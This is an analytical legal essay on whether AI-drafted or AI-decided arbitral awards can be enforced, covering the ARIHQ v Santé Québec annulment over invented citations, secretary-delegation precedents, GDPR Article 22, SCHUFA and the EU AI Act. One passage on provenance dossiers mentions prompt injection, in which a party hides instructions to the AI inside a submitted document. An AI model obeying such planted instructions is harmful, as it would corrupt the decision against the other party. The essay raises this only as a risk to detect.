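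Suppose the contractor is German, the seat of the arbitration is Amsterdam, and the owner keeps its money in Singapore. The contractor asks a Singapore court to enforce the program's award. Even the filing requirements may be hard to meet, because Article IV of the New York Convention requires an authenticated award, and authentication usually means proving the arbitrator's signature.

The owner might first object that a program is not a proper tribunal. This objection is weak because the parties chose the program, and under Article V(1)(d) their agreement on the composition of the tribunal takes priority over the law of the seat. But the owner could also ask the Dutch courts to set the award aside, which they might do because Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. Ortolani points out that the Singapore court could then refuse enforcement under Article V(1)(e). The parties'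 agreement would not help the contractor on that ground, so it may have lost the award by choosing Amsterdam as the seat. If the seat had been in a country whose statute does not say whether an arbitrator must be human, the owner would have needed another reason to challenge the award.

Article V(1)(b) protects a party's chance to present its case. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's article on enforcement warns that AI reasoning may introduce arguments or authorities that neither side raised. If a better program spotted the waiver issue by itself and awarded $60,000, the result would be right, but the contractor would have had no chance to answer the point. It could resist the award for that reason, just as it could if a human arbitrator had done the same.

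The broadest ground for refusing enforcement is public policy under Article V(2)(b), which a court can raise even if the owner does not. *Public Policy and the Enforcement of AI-Generated Arbitral Awards* (2025) identifies three concerns here: the natural-person requirement, the need for a reasoned award and the risk of algorithmic bias. It concludes that party autonomy could in principle accommodate AI but that current legal frameworks pose significant obstacles. Courts in most countries interpret public policy narrowly, however, and a court that found nothing wrong with the procedure might hesitate to refuse enforcement only because software wrote the award.

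The three specialists disagree on which objections to enforcement the parties' consent can overcome. Nappert holds that consent can override the grounds in Article V(1) but never those in Article V(2). Ast would apply public policy only to protect people who could not understand what they were accepting, and would not let it defeat the informed choice of sophisticated parties. Ortolani adds that European legislation on AI may forbid some arrangements even if the parties want them. Nappert's division follows the structure of the treaty most closely, but Ast's concern about consent is likely to influence what a judge regards as contrary to public policy. For example, an award against a consumer who clicked through a standard form would look more objectionable than one between two construction firms.

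None of the three thinks the Convention needs rewriting. Ortolani sees little willingness among governments to revise it and warns that a new text could divide the member states for years between those bound by the new version and those bound only by the old. He thinks a non-binding recommendation on how to interpret the present text is more realistic.

### A proposal with two tracks

*The Algorithmic Arbitrator* (2026), in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, proposes different conditions for two kinds of case. In the first, human arbitrators remain fully responsible for finding the facts, for the legal reasoning and for the award they sign. They may use AI to handle documents, translate, look things up and draft, but they must disclose this. Both sides must have equal access to the tools, and the software version in use must be strictly controlled.

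On the second track, a certified AI system decides the merits. The article recommends this only for small, supervised pilot projects with highly structured disputes of low value and high volume. The parties must consent explicitly. The provider must freeze the system's configuration, so that claimants at different times face the same program, and must keep logs that reveal tampering. A human provides a "backstop" on legality and due process.

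A claim for a refund on an undelivered parcel would suit this track much better than the flooring dispute, which depends on the meaning of an email exchange. Human review might not help there, because the reviewer checks whether the process was lawful and fair. A reviewer could confirm that both sides had notice and that the program received every exhibit, and still let the mistaken $80,000 award stand.

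The framework also includes an "AI Usage and Provenance Dossier" for the court, scaled to the case. It would identify the tools and their versions, record digital fingerprints of the files, include sealed logs, report anything that went wrong and state how far anyone can explain the system's output. It is meant to let a judge apply the existing grounds for refusal without retrying the case. If the owner complained that the program never read the manager's reply, the dossier could show whether the file had reached the program. It could also help to detect prompt injection, in which a party hides instructions to the AI inside a document. According to the article, such records provide evidence of tampering with logged steps, but do not guarantee that the log is complete or the decision correct.

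A service in which AI proposes the findings and outcome and a human signs the award fits neither track well. Under the first track, AI may draft, but the arbitrators are expected to find the facts and do the reasoning. Under the second, the AI's decision on the merits is meant to be the actual decision.

Even thorough records would not satisfy a law that requires the arbitrator to be a natural person, so second-track awards would need a seat whose law does not address the question or a legislature willing to make an exception. A provider could try to avoid the problem by appointing the backstop reviewer as arbitrator and having that person sign the award. The award would then have a human name on it, but if the reviewer had checked only the procedure, the program alone would have decided the merits.

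## When does a human-signed award count as delegated to AI?

A human signature removes most of the objections to an award made by AI alone, but the losing side can still argue that the arbitrator delegated the decision instead of just getting help with it. The rule against delegation is much older than AI. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's judgment, so the arbitrator may not pass the job to someone else without the parties' permission. In April 2026 a Canadian court applied the rule to an arbitrator who had used AI, and set the award aside. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this was the first publicly reported case of a court setting aside an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

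### The Quebec award

The Quebec Superior Court decided *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, usually called ARIHQ, in 2026. Centre de Santé Osman, a private company that houses and cares for adults, had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority in Montreal for a period between 2019 and 2022 when it had beds available but no residents.

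The contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such companies, did not send the notice until 1 August 2024. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

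Osman and the association asked the court to set the award aside on two grounds. They first argued that it offended public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code does not let parties agree on their own limitation period (the time allowed for bringing a claim), which is three years for a breach of contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this ground because a court cannot set aside an award for a legal error, even about a rule of public policy, unless the result itself offends public policy. He also held that the 90 days were a deadline for giving notice, not a limitation period. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar clause, which gave a building contractor 120 days to notify the owner of a claim.

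The second ground was that Jeanniot had breached the arbitral procedure by delegating part of his decision to AI. His own legal reasoning cited an academic article, three court judgments and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The three judgments do not exist, and their reference numbers lead to unrelated cases. The arbitral award, which he cited for a 30-day deadline in a contract, does not exist either. The nearest real match is a labour tribunal's ruling on a 30-day deadline in a statute.

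The health authority replied that the use of AI is not among the grounds for setting an award aside. Sheehan agreed, but held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that arbitrator. He gave several reasons for a ban on delegation. Writing out the reasons for a decision often reveals that a first impression was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their opinion. And the public would lose confidence in arbitration if arbitrators passed their work to others.

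The authority also relied on rulings that upheld visa decisions by Canadian immigration officers who used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' files. Chinook contains no AI for making decisions, and Sheehan found that those rulings depended on evidence that the officers had made the decisions themselves.

Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. There is no public report of an appeal.

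The judgment leaves arbitrators considerable room to use AI. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and the rule against delegation does not stop an arbitrator from using clerks, research assistants or help with translation and citations. He said that wrong references or the use of AI as a drafting tool do not necessarily invalidate an award. A court should weigh how serious the breach was and how far it affected the award and the integrity of the procedure.

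### What did the arbitrator do wrong?

Jeanniot later told the journal *Global Arbitration Review*, according to Mayer Brown, that he had written the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities. He admitted that he had not checked them. The judgment records no evidence from him about how he wrote the award, so Sheehan had to infer this from the text.

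If Jeanniot's account is true, he was careless, but the program did not choose the outcome. Lawyers often reach a conclusion and then look for cases to support it, which is a poor way to decide a legal question, but the conclusion is still their own. The false citations proved that Jeanniot had not checked his sources, but they were much weaker evidence that he had let a program decide the case. That inference was still fair on the evidence before the court.

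Commentators disagree about what the fault was. Blake (2026) states the broadest lesson in her title, *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. The judgment gives her some support, because Sheehan wrote that the arbitrator the parties chose should draft the decision. He also cited the Canadian Judicial Council as forbidding judges to delegate drafting to AI, although the passage he quoted forbids them to delegate decision-making power. But a complete ban on AI drafting is hard to reconcile with his later remark that an award may survive the use of AI as a drafting tool.

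Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* places the fault in Jeanniot's failure to check that the authorities were real. On this view, the court would not have overturned the award for his use of AI alone. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* treats the citations as evidence of a more serious fault, that Jeanniot had gone beyond assistance and delegated the whole decision to AI. The law firm writes that the court could see this because every authority was either invented or irrelevant. *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, by the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2026), likewise calls the citations the "smoking gun".

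Another possible reading is that the award had no real reasons left once the court disregarded the invented authorities. Sheehan cited an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal had refused to let an award without reasons stand. But Jeanniot also relied on freedom of contract and the need for quick, predictable procedures, and those arguments are reasons even if they are thin.

The readings lead to different results in other cases.

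| What the arbitrator does | If AI may not write reasons | If the fault is failing to verify citations | If the fault is handing over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets AI decide and write the award, and checks nothing | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Writes the award, then adds AI citations without checking them (Jeanniot's account) | Fault, for the added passages | Fault | No fault |
| Checks every citation in an AI draft, then signs without opening the evidence | Fault | No fault | Fault |
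| Decides the case, has AI write it up and corrects the text | Fault | No fault | No fault |

The third row matters most for AI-drafted, human-signed awards. In the flooring dispute, an arbitrator who checked only the citations in the $80,000 draft would find nothing false and pass a verification test, but would still have left the decision to the program. The last reading best fits the rule's purpose, because the parties chose the arbitrator to exercise judgment, but it is also the hardest to prove.

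### Arbitrators' secretaries

Courts dealt with a similar problem before AI, because arbitrators in large cases often have a secretary or assistant, usually a younger lawyer, who organises the file and sometimes drafts parts of the award.

The best-known dispute followed the Yukos awards of July 2014, in which a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos more than $50 billion. The tribunal's assistant had billed about 3,000 hours, more than any of the three arbitrators. Russia hired a linguist, who concluded from the writing style that the assistant had written most of the main sections. In 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal held that even if this was true, it would not justify setting the awards aside, because the arbitrators had adopted the text and taken responsibility for it. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place.

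In *P v Q* (2017), the chairman of a London tribunal tried to email his secretary for a reaction to a party's letter, but accidentally sent the message to that party's law firm. The party asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had left too much of the work to the chairman and the secretary. Mr Justice Popplewell refused. He held that arbitrators must make the decision personally and that it is best practice not to ask a secretary for views on the merits. But an arbitrator who hears a secretary's opinion can still reach an independent decision, as judges do when they discuss a case with their assistants.

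Under both decisions, an arbitrator may use someone else's words and even hear someone else's opinion. If the same approach applies to AI, an arbitrator may sign text that a program wrote, provided that the arbitrator made the decision. The law firm Aceris Law is stricter about prompts, warning that an arbitrator who asks an AI system "Which party has the stronger argument?" is asking it to adjudicate. Under the standard in *P v Q*, the question alone would probably not be enough to show delegation, and a court would look at what the arbitrator did with the answer. Aceris Law also considers the use of the output relevant, so the two differ partly because Aceris Law describes prudent practice and *P v Q* sets the legal minimum.

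The comparison is weaker when the AI draft comes first. The Yukos arbitrators had sat through the hearings and knew the case before they adopted anyone's draft. An arbitrator who receives an $80,000 draft award in a documents-only case may know the dispute mainly through that draft, and taking responsibility for the text does not change that. A closer case is from 1989, when Italy's highest court annulled an award because the arbitrators, who had no legal training, had left the legal questions to a lawyer. They could not judge for themselves whether the lawyer was right.

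A secretary can also explain a draft. If the arbitrator asks why the draft doesn't mention the site manager's reply, the secretary may admit missing the email. A program will answer too, but it generates its answer afterwards, and that answer may not describe how it produced the draft. But an arbitrator can have a program draft an award for each side and compare the two, which few secretaries would have time to do.

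Confidentiality is another difference. A secretary works under the tribunal's duty of confidentiality, while some AI tools retain what users enter or train on it. The College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Should I use generative AI as an arbitrator* distinguishes these tools from closed systems designed to prevent this. Sheehan's warning that anything typed into an AI tool enters its database and may appear in answers to other people is therefore too broad. An arbitrator who pastes witness statements into a public chatbot may well breach the duty of confidentiality. A closed platform that the parties have agreed to use is much more like a secretary.

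### What the guidelines allow

Arbitral institutions have tried to set limits in advance. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, issued a guideline in 2025. Under clause 8.2, as quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, arbitrators may use AI to process information more accurately and efficiently but should not "relinquish their decision-making powers". They should also avoid delegating legal analysis, research or the interpretation of facts and law to AI if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions".

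That condition is difficult to apply. Legal research is meant to influence a decision, so on a literal reading an arbitrator could use AI research only when it made no difference. It is more workable to read the condition as allowing arbitrators to use the research if they check it and draw the conclusions themselves. Even then, an arbitrator who works from an AI draft of the whole award would have trouble complying, because the program has already applied the law to the facts.

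The guideline also defines "AI Tool" too broadly. Reed Smith's *International Arbitration Focus Newsletter* points out that the definition covers the spell checker in Microsoft Word. The guideline defines generative AI separately but uses that definition only once, in a model procedural order.

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, a non-profit that promotes arbitration of technology disputes, published its guidelines in 2024. They forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI or to let it replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. If a tool cannot cite sources that can be checked independently, arbitrators must not assume that the sources exist. Jeanniot's award would have stood if he had followed this rule. The guidelines also tell arbitrators not to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first disclosing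 it to the parties and, where practical, letting them comment.

According to Adams and Reese's *AI in Arbitration*, the American Arbitration Association's standards, which apply to its arbitrators generally, require them to review the evidence directly, check AI outputs against trusted material and avoid shortcuts that lower quality. The first of these duties would settle the flooring case, since an arbitrator who complied with it would read the emails. The association's *Should AI Be Unleashed or Restrained in Arbitration?* describes separate guidance that advises arbitrators to disclose any intended use of AI that could materially affect the arbitration. Bodies in Stockholm, Vienna and China have also issued guidelines.

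Judge McNall, a tax judge in England, has given one example of how a judge can comply. In a decision quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone, he disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents and had satisfied himself about the summaries. A losing party who reads the disclosure knows what the AI did and what the judge says he checked.

Most of these texts are advice and carry no penalty of their own. A text may have more legal effect if the parties adopt it, for example in the procedural order that an arbitrator issues at the start of a case. The text then becomes part of the agreed procedure, and a court that followed ARIHQ could set the award aside for a serious breach.

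### Proof without invented citations

John LaPaglia had much less evidence than Osman did. He bought computer games on Steam, an online store run by the American company Valve, and brought an arbitration claiming that Valve's monopoly had raised prices. He lost in January 2025. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to vacate the award on three grounds. He objected that the arbitrator had combined his case with those of 22 other people and had refused to admit an expert report, and he alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

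The arbitrator held ten days of hearings, which produced a transcript of about 2,000 pages. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last written submissions, over Christmas and New Year. According to the petition, he had told the parties that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands, and that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. The award also contained statements about the games industry that nobody had made in the case, including one that horror elements were "paying off" for the gaming platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that an AI probably had.

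None of this is strong evidence that the arbitrator used AI to write the award. Twenty-nine pages in 15 days is about two pages a day, and many people hurry before a holiday. An arbitrator who uses ChatGPT for a club article has not necessarily used it for an award. Users have made many popular horror games on Roblox, though the petition called the Roblox statement false on the ground that Roblox is a children's game with no horror elements. The arbitrator may have known about the horror games or looked them up. A party could legitimately complain that the arbitrator relied on facts from outside the record, but the complaint would be the same if no AI had been involved.

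ChatGPT's opinion is the weakest evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably recognise machine-written text. The faults it found, such as awkward phrasing and redundancy, are also common in human legal writing. Valve argued that this opinion was the petition's only purported evidence of AI use, though the petition offered slightly more. Valve also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, traced the words to an old printed summary of other cases.

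Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed LaPaglia's petition to vacate the award on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so the case leaves open whether AI authorship is a ground for vacating an award under the Federal Arbitration Act. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), LaPaglia could not base jurisdiction on the federal antitrust claims in the underlying arbitration either. He therefore needed a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000, and his was worth too little.

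Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. Analysing the writing style, as Russia's linguist did in the Yukos litigation, could at most show who wrote the words, which is not enough to prove delegation after *P v Q* and Yukos. An arbitrator may have decided the case and then had a program write it up, or may have rewritten a program's decision in their own style.

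Time records are better evidence, at least in extreme cases. If an arbitrator billed 20 minutes for a case with 2,000 pages of evidence, a court could reasonably infer that someone or something else did the work. The best evidence would be the prompts, the drafts and a log of which documents the arbitrator opened. In the flooring case, a first prompt of "decide this dispute and write the award" and a log showing that the arbitrator never opened the emails would be almost enough to show delegation.

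The losing party will seldom get these records. Courts protect the secrecy of arbitrators' deliberations, and some institutions' rules, such as the American Arbitration Association's, also stop the parties from calling the arbitrator as a witness. Sheehan used this secrecy to explain why arbitrators must not delegate, but it also hides the evidence when they do. Adams and Reese expect that courts, institutions and legislatures will have to give clearer answers on access to prompts and search histories.

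Detection will probably also become harder as the tools improve. A program that checks its citations against a legal database is less likely to leave the kind of evidence that Osman found. The method that worked in Quebec therefore catches an arbitrator who carelessly signs a program's output only if the program is a poor one.

Arbitrators can make it easier to prove that they decided the case themselves. Mayer Brown recommends that they keep a clear record of how they used AI. A dated note of the arbitrator's own provisional view, written before opening the AI draft, would be particularly persuasive.

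### Whether delegation changed the result

Even if a party proves delegation, most courts will also ask whether it mattered. Sheehan found that it probably had, because the invented cases were central to the reasoning and a proper check might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. This finding was debatable, because the real Court of Appeal decision on the 120-day clause supported Jeanniot's conclusion and a proper check might have confirmed it. But the parties' arguments also mentioned an arbitrator who had decided the same issue differently.

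English law similarly allows a court to set aside an award for a serious irregularity only if the irregularity caused substantial injustice. According to Mayer Brown, this means that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. The firm suggests that in France, a party could argue that the tribunal departed from its mandate if AI in effect replaced the arbitrator.

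For awards enforced abroad, the closest ground for a challenge is Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, which lets a court refuse enforcement if the tribunal or the procedure was not what the parties had agreed. Kluwer Arbitration Blog notes that the Quebec provision closely mirrors this article, as does a provision in the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have used for their arbitration statutes. ARIHQ may therefore influence courts well outside Canada, but those courts apply different thresholds. Some ask whether the irregularity caused substantial injustice, and others require proof that the outcome would have been different.

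The stricter test is very hard to meet in a delegation case. Even if the warehouse owner could prove that the arbitrator had signed the $80,000 draft unread, it would still have to show that a real decision would have been different. To do that, it would have to persuade the court that the contractor had waived the notice requirement, but this goes to the merits, which the court is not supposed to re-examine. The test that Sheehan applied is easier to use, because the owner would only have to show that the arbitrator might have reconsidered.

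A court could also treat the loss of the chosen decision-maker as sufficient harm in itself. LaPaglia's petition cited *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a US appeals court vacated an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel. Nobody could determine whether the impostor had influenced the other arbitrators, and the court did not require the losing party to prove it. Delegation to AI raises the same difficulty, since even the arbitrator may not know how much an AI draft influenced the result. The comparison is limited because an impostor on the panel is always a defect, while many uses of AI are harmless.

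### When the parties agree to an AI draft

The test in ARIHQ compares the procedure the parties agreed on with the one that took place, so their consent to AI can change the answer. Arbitration Matters suggests that parties may entrust part or even all of the decision to AI, and would then have very little room to challenge the award.

Parties who use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator consent in Rule R-2(c) to a preliminary decision by the program, which a human then reviews and revises as needed. They probably cannot object later that a program wrote the draft. But an arbitrator who signs it without reading the file has not done the review they agreed to. The court then has to decide whether the arbitrator reviewed the case, regardless of who wrote the first version.

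The parties' consent also has to cover how the arbitrator actually used AI. Speakers at a panel discussion reported by the American Arbitration Association stressed that parties must knowingly agree to any trade-off between human involvement and cost, and that neither arbitrators nor institutions should presume their agreement. An arbitrator who mentions at the first meeting that he "may use AI tools" has probably given enough warning for research and summaries, but parties who say nothing in response have hardly agreed to let a program decide who wins.

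But under section 73 of the English Arbitration Act, a party that continues with a case without objecting may lose the right to complain later about anything it could have discovered with reasonable diligence. If an arbitrator announces that a program will draft the award, a party that dislikes the plan should therefore object at once. Mayer Brown thinks this rule cannot apply when invented authorities first appear in the final award, because the parties had no earlier chance to find them.

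Some protections may also apply even when the parties have agreed to the use of AI. A party could argue that it had no chance to answer a point that the program introduced, and a statute such as California's new ban on delegating decisions to generative AI may limit what the parties can authorise. In the flooring case, an owner that had agreed to the AI process could not complain that a program wrote the $80,000 award, but could complain that the arbitrator never opened the emails. The owner would normally need the platform's records to prove this.

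## What do data protection and AI laws count as human involvement?

Arbitration law gives the warehouse owner little chance of getting the platform's records, but data protection law gives some people a better chance. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and organisations may make such decisions only in limited circumstances. Both rules depend on whether the decision counts as automated, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much a human must do for a decision not to count.

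The central provision is Article 22, which is still in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An arbitral award has legal effects, so most of the argument about an AI-drafted award is over the word "solely".

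A loose reading of that word would make the rule easy to avoid, but joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 rule out token involvement. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, public guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". On that description alone, one signature might be enough. The joint guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. An arbitrator who signs the $80,000 draft without opening the emails has the authority and probably the competence, but has not considered the data.

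### When a score is already the decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and gives lenders the resulting score. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some of that data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that its customers made the actual decisions.

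The Court disagreed, holding that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effects were significant enough because the German court that referred the case had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court therefore treated the score itself as the automated decision, since it played a "determining role".

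This reasoning places the decision with the agency rather than the lender, so the Court didn't have to examine how carefully the lender's staff had considered the application. The Court was concerned that treating the score as merely preparatory would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation because it had not made a decision, and the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, so it could not explain it to her either.

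### From credit scores to draft awards

In an AI-drafted arbitration, the program corresponds to SCHUFA and the arbitrator to the lender. If arbitrators sign almost every draft without changing the outcome, a party could argue that the draft is the decision and the signature only puts it into effect. This argument is stronger than OQ's in one respect, because a lender still has to turn a score into a yes or no, while a draft award already states the winner, the sum and the reasons.

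The override rate could then become legal evidence. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court of Justice had relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. A court dealing with draft awards would need a similar account of how arbitrators behave. It might well find that the drafts had a determining role if arbitrators changed the outcome in 3 cases out of 100, but that finding would be much harder to make if they changed it in 30. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage.

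A low override rate does not prove reliance, however, because careful arbitrators may agree with good drafts. Lenders usually cannot redo SCHUFA's calculation, but an arbitrator has the evidence and can decide the case afresh. A service with a low rate could defend itself with notes its arbitrators made of their own views before seeing the drafts. Without such evidence, a court might infer reliance from the results, much as the German court did.

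What the arbitrator does before the program drafts the award also matters. If an arbitrator on the American Arbitration Association's platform adds waiver as an issue at that stage, the draft is no longer the product of automated processing alone. If the arbitrator only clicks through the earlier steps, the situation is again close to the one in SCHUFA.

A party relying on the ruling would face two objections. First, the Court tied its concern about a gap to a situation with three participants, where the agency and the lender were separate and each lacked something OQ needed. An institution that both runs the program and administers the case can explain both. A court might then treat the arbitrator as the decision-maker and ask only whether the review was genuine. Second, the GDPR's preamble describes automated decisions as evaluating "personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability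 or economic situation. A credit score does that, but a finding that an email went to the wrong address mostly does not. Article 22 is worded more broadly than the preamble, so this second objection is arguable but not decisive.

### Companies, consent and finality

The biggest limit on Article 22 is that the GDPR protects only natural persons. If the contractor and the warehouse owner are both companies, neither can use the article against the award, however little the arbitrator did. This excludes much of commercial arbitration. But a warehouse owner who was a sole trader could invoke the article over an identical draft, because a sole trader is a natural person.

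Even for individuals, Article 22 allows automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract between that person and the organisation responsible for the data, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An AI arbitration service would naturally rely on consent, since it already has to obtain the parties' agreement. But under the GDPR people can withdraw consent at any time, so a sole trader who expected to lose might withdraw it just before the award. The contract exception avoids that problem, but it is hard to show that an automated decision is necessary when a human arbitrator could decide the same case.

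A service that relies on consent or contract must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights are hard to reconcile with the finality of an award, so the service would have to offer human intervention before the award becomes final, for instance by keeping the program's decision provisional for two weeks while either party could ask a person to reconsider it. If the decision counts as automated because an arbitrator signed the program's draft uncritically, having the same arbitrator sign it uncritically again would hardly provide the required human intervention.

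A national payment-order procedure would more naturally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The Court held in SCHUFA that the safeguards in such a law must include human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision. The Estonian debtor's right to object without giving reasons meets much of this requirement, because an objection takes the dispute to a judge.

### The AI Act and programs that draft awards

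The EU's AI Act instead regulates the program according to its intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping judges to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a set of facts. The same entry covers systems that alternative dispute resolution (ADR) bodies, such as arbitral institutions, use "in a similar way". High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users have extra duties.

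The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not change what a system is for. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a review stage. The guidelines treat human oversight as something the rules require of a high-risk system. Under Article 22, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rule.

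The entry applies to arbitration between businesses as well as to consumer cases, if the outcome has legal effects, as a binding award does. It would probably not cover the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator or the non-binding awards that parties can choose under the association's rules. It also covers a program whose outcome binds only one side, as when a consumer scheme binds the trader but leaves the consumer free to sue.

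Some tools within the entry are exempt because they do not materially influence the decision. They include programs for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improving work a human has already finished. The Commission would deny the preparatory exemption to any program that gives a specific recommendation on the case, such as an award of $80,000. Splitting the work among several agents would not secure an exemption, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influences the decision.

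Whether a program is high-risk can depend more on when it is used than on how sophisticated it is. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* describes a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft does not address. The Commission would exempt this program from the high-risk category as long as it does not suggest answers. In the flooring dispute, an arbitrator could write an $80,000 award and then learn from such a program that the draft never mentions the manager's reply. The program would improve the result, but only after the arbitrator had done the reasoning. A program that wrote the first draft of the same award would be high-risk.

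The Commission is less convincing on timelines. It says a program that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence falls outside the entry because it only organises material. But choosing which events belong on a timeline takes some judgment about what matters. An arbitrator who trusts a timeline that omits the manager's reply will award $80,000, just as if a program had drafted the award. The Commission says its view could change if a program goes beyond transcribing a hearing and selects the key arguments. The same reasoning should apply to a program that selects the key events.

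The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed in July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

### A "human-driven" decision

The Act's clearest statement about who should decide is in recital 61 of its preamble, which allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". "Driven" suggests that the judge must do more than approve the result at the end. A judge who signs a program's reasoning without reading it would seem to fall short of this, even though the signature makes the decision final.

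A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a prohibition by itself, and this sentence is about judges. The Act does not list AI arbitrators among its banned practices. The Commission's focus on a program's purpose suggests that the high-risk entry covers an AI-only service like Arbitrus. The provider might argue that it doesn't, because a program with no arbitrator has nobody to "assist", but it would be strange if a provider could escape the rules by removing the human.

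Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

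These requirements concern what the overseer is able to do. Neither article expressly requires an arbitrator to open the exhibits or reach an independent view, so one with excellent training, a clear interface and full power to rewrite the draft could still sign it after two minutes. A party could argue that an overseer with five days and a small fixed fee lacks the support that Article 26 requires. But that complaint would be about the institution's arrangements, and proving it would not automatically invalidate the award.

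These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them for this group of systems because technical standards and national arrangements were late. A system already on the market by the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendment sets no such deadline for private arbitration services, so one launched in the EU before December 2027 could stay outside the rules for years.

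The Act also covers only AI systems, and its definition generally excludes software that follows rules written entirely by people. The Estonian payment-order software seems to be of that kind. The Act could therefore apply strict duties to an AI program that drafts payment orders for a judge to review, but not to a simpler program that issues them by itself. Article 22 of the GDPR avoids this gap because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

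### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

UK statute now says that a human rubber stamp does not count as human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), with Articles 22A to 22D. Most of the new text was not yet in force in late January 2026, but it has since replaced the old article, according to Eduverse.

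Article 22A counts a decision as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The involvement must be in taking the decision, so a provider could not count someone who helped to train the program or who hears a complaint afterwards. An arbitrator who signs the program's draft does take part, so the dispute would be about whether that involvement was meaningful.

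The statute does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This factor is useful for a loan or job application, but it does little to distinguish an arbitrator who has read the file from one who has not. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. The regulations could, for example, provide that a signature counts only if the signatory had the underlying evidence and enough time to read it, or they could set a weaker requirement.

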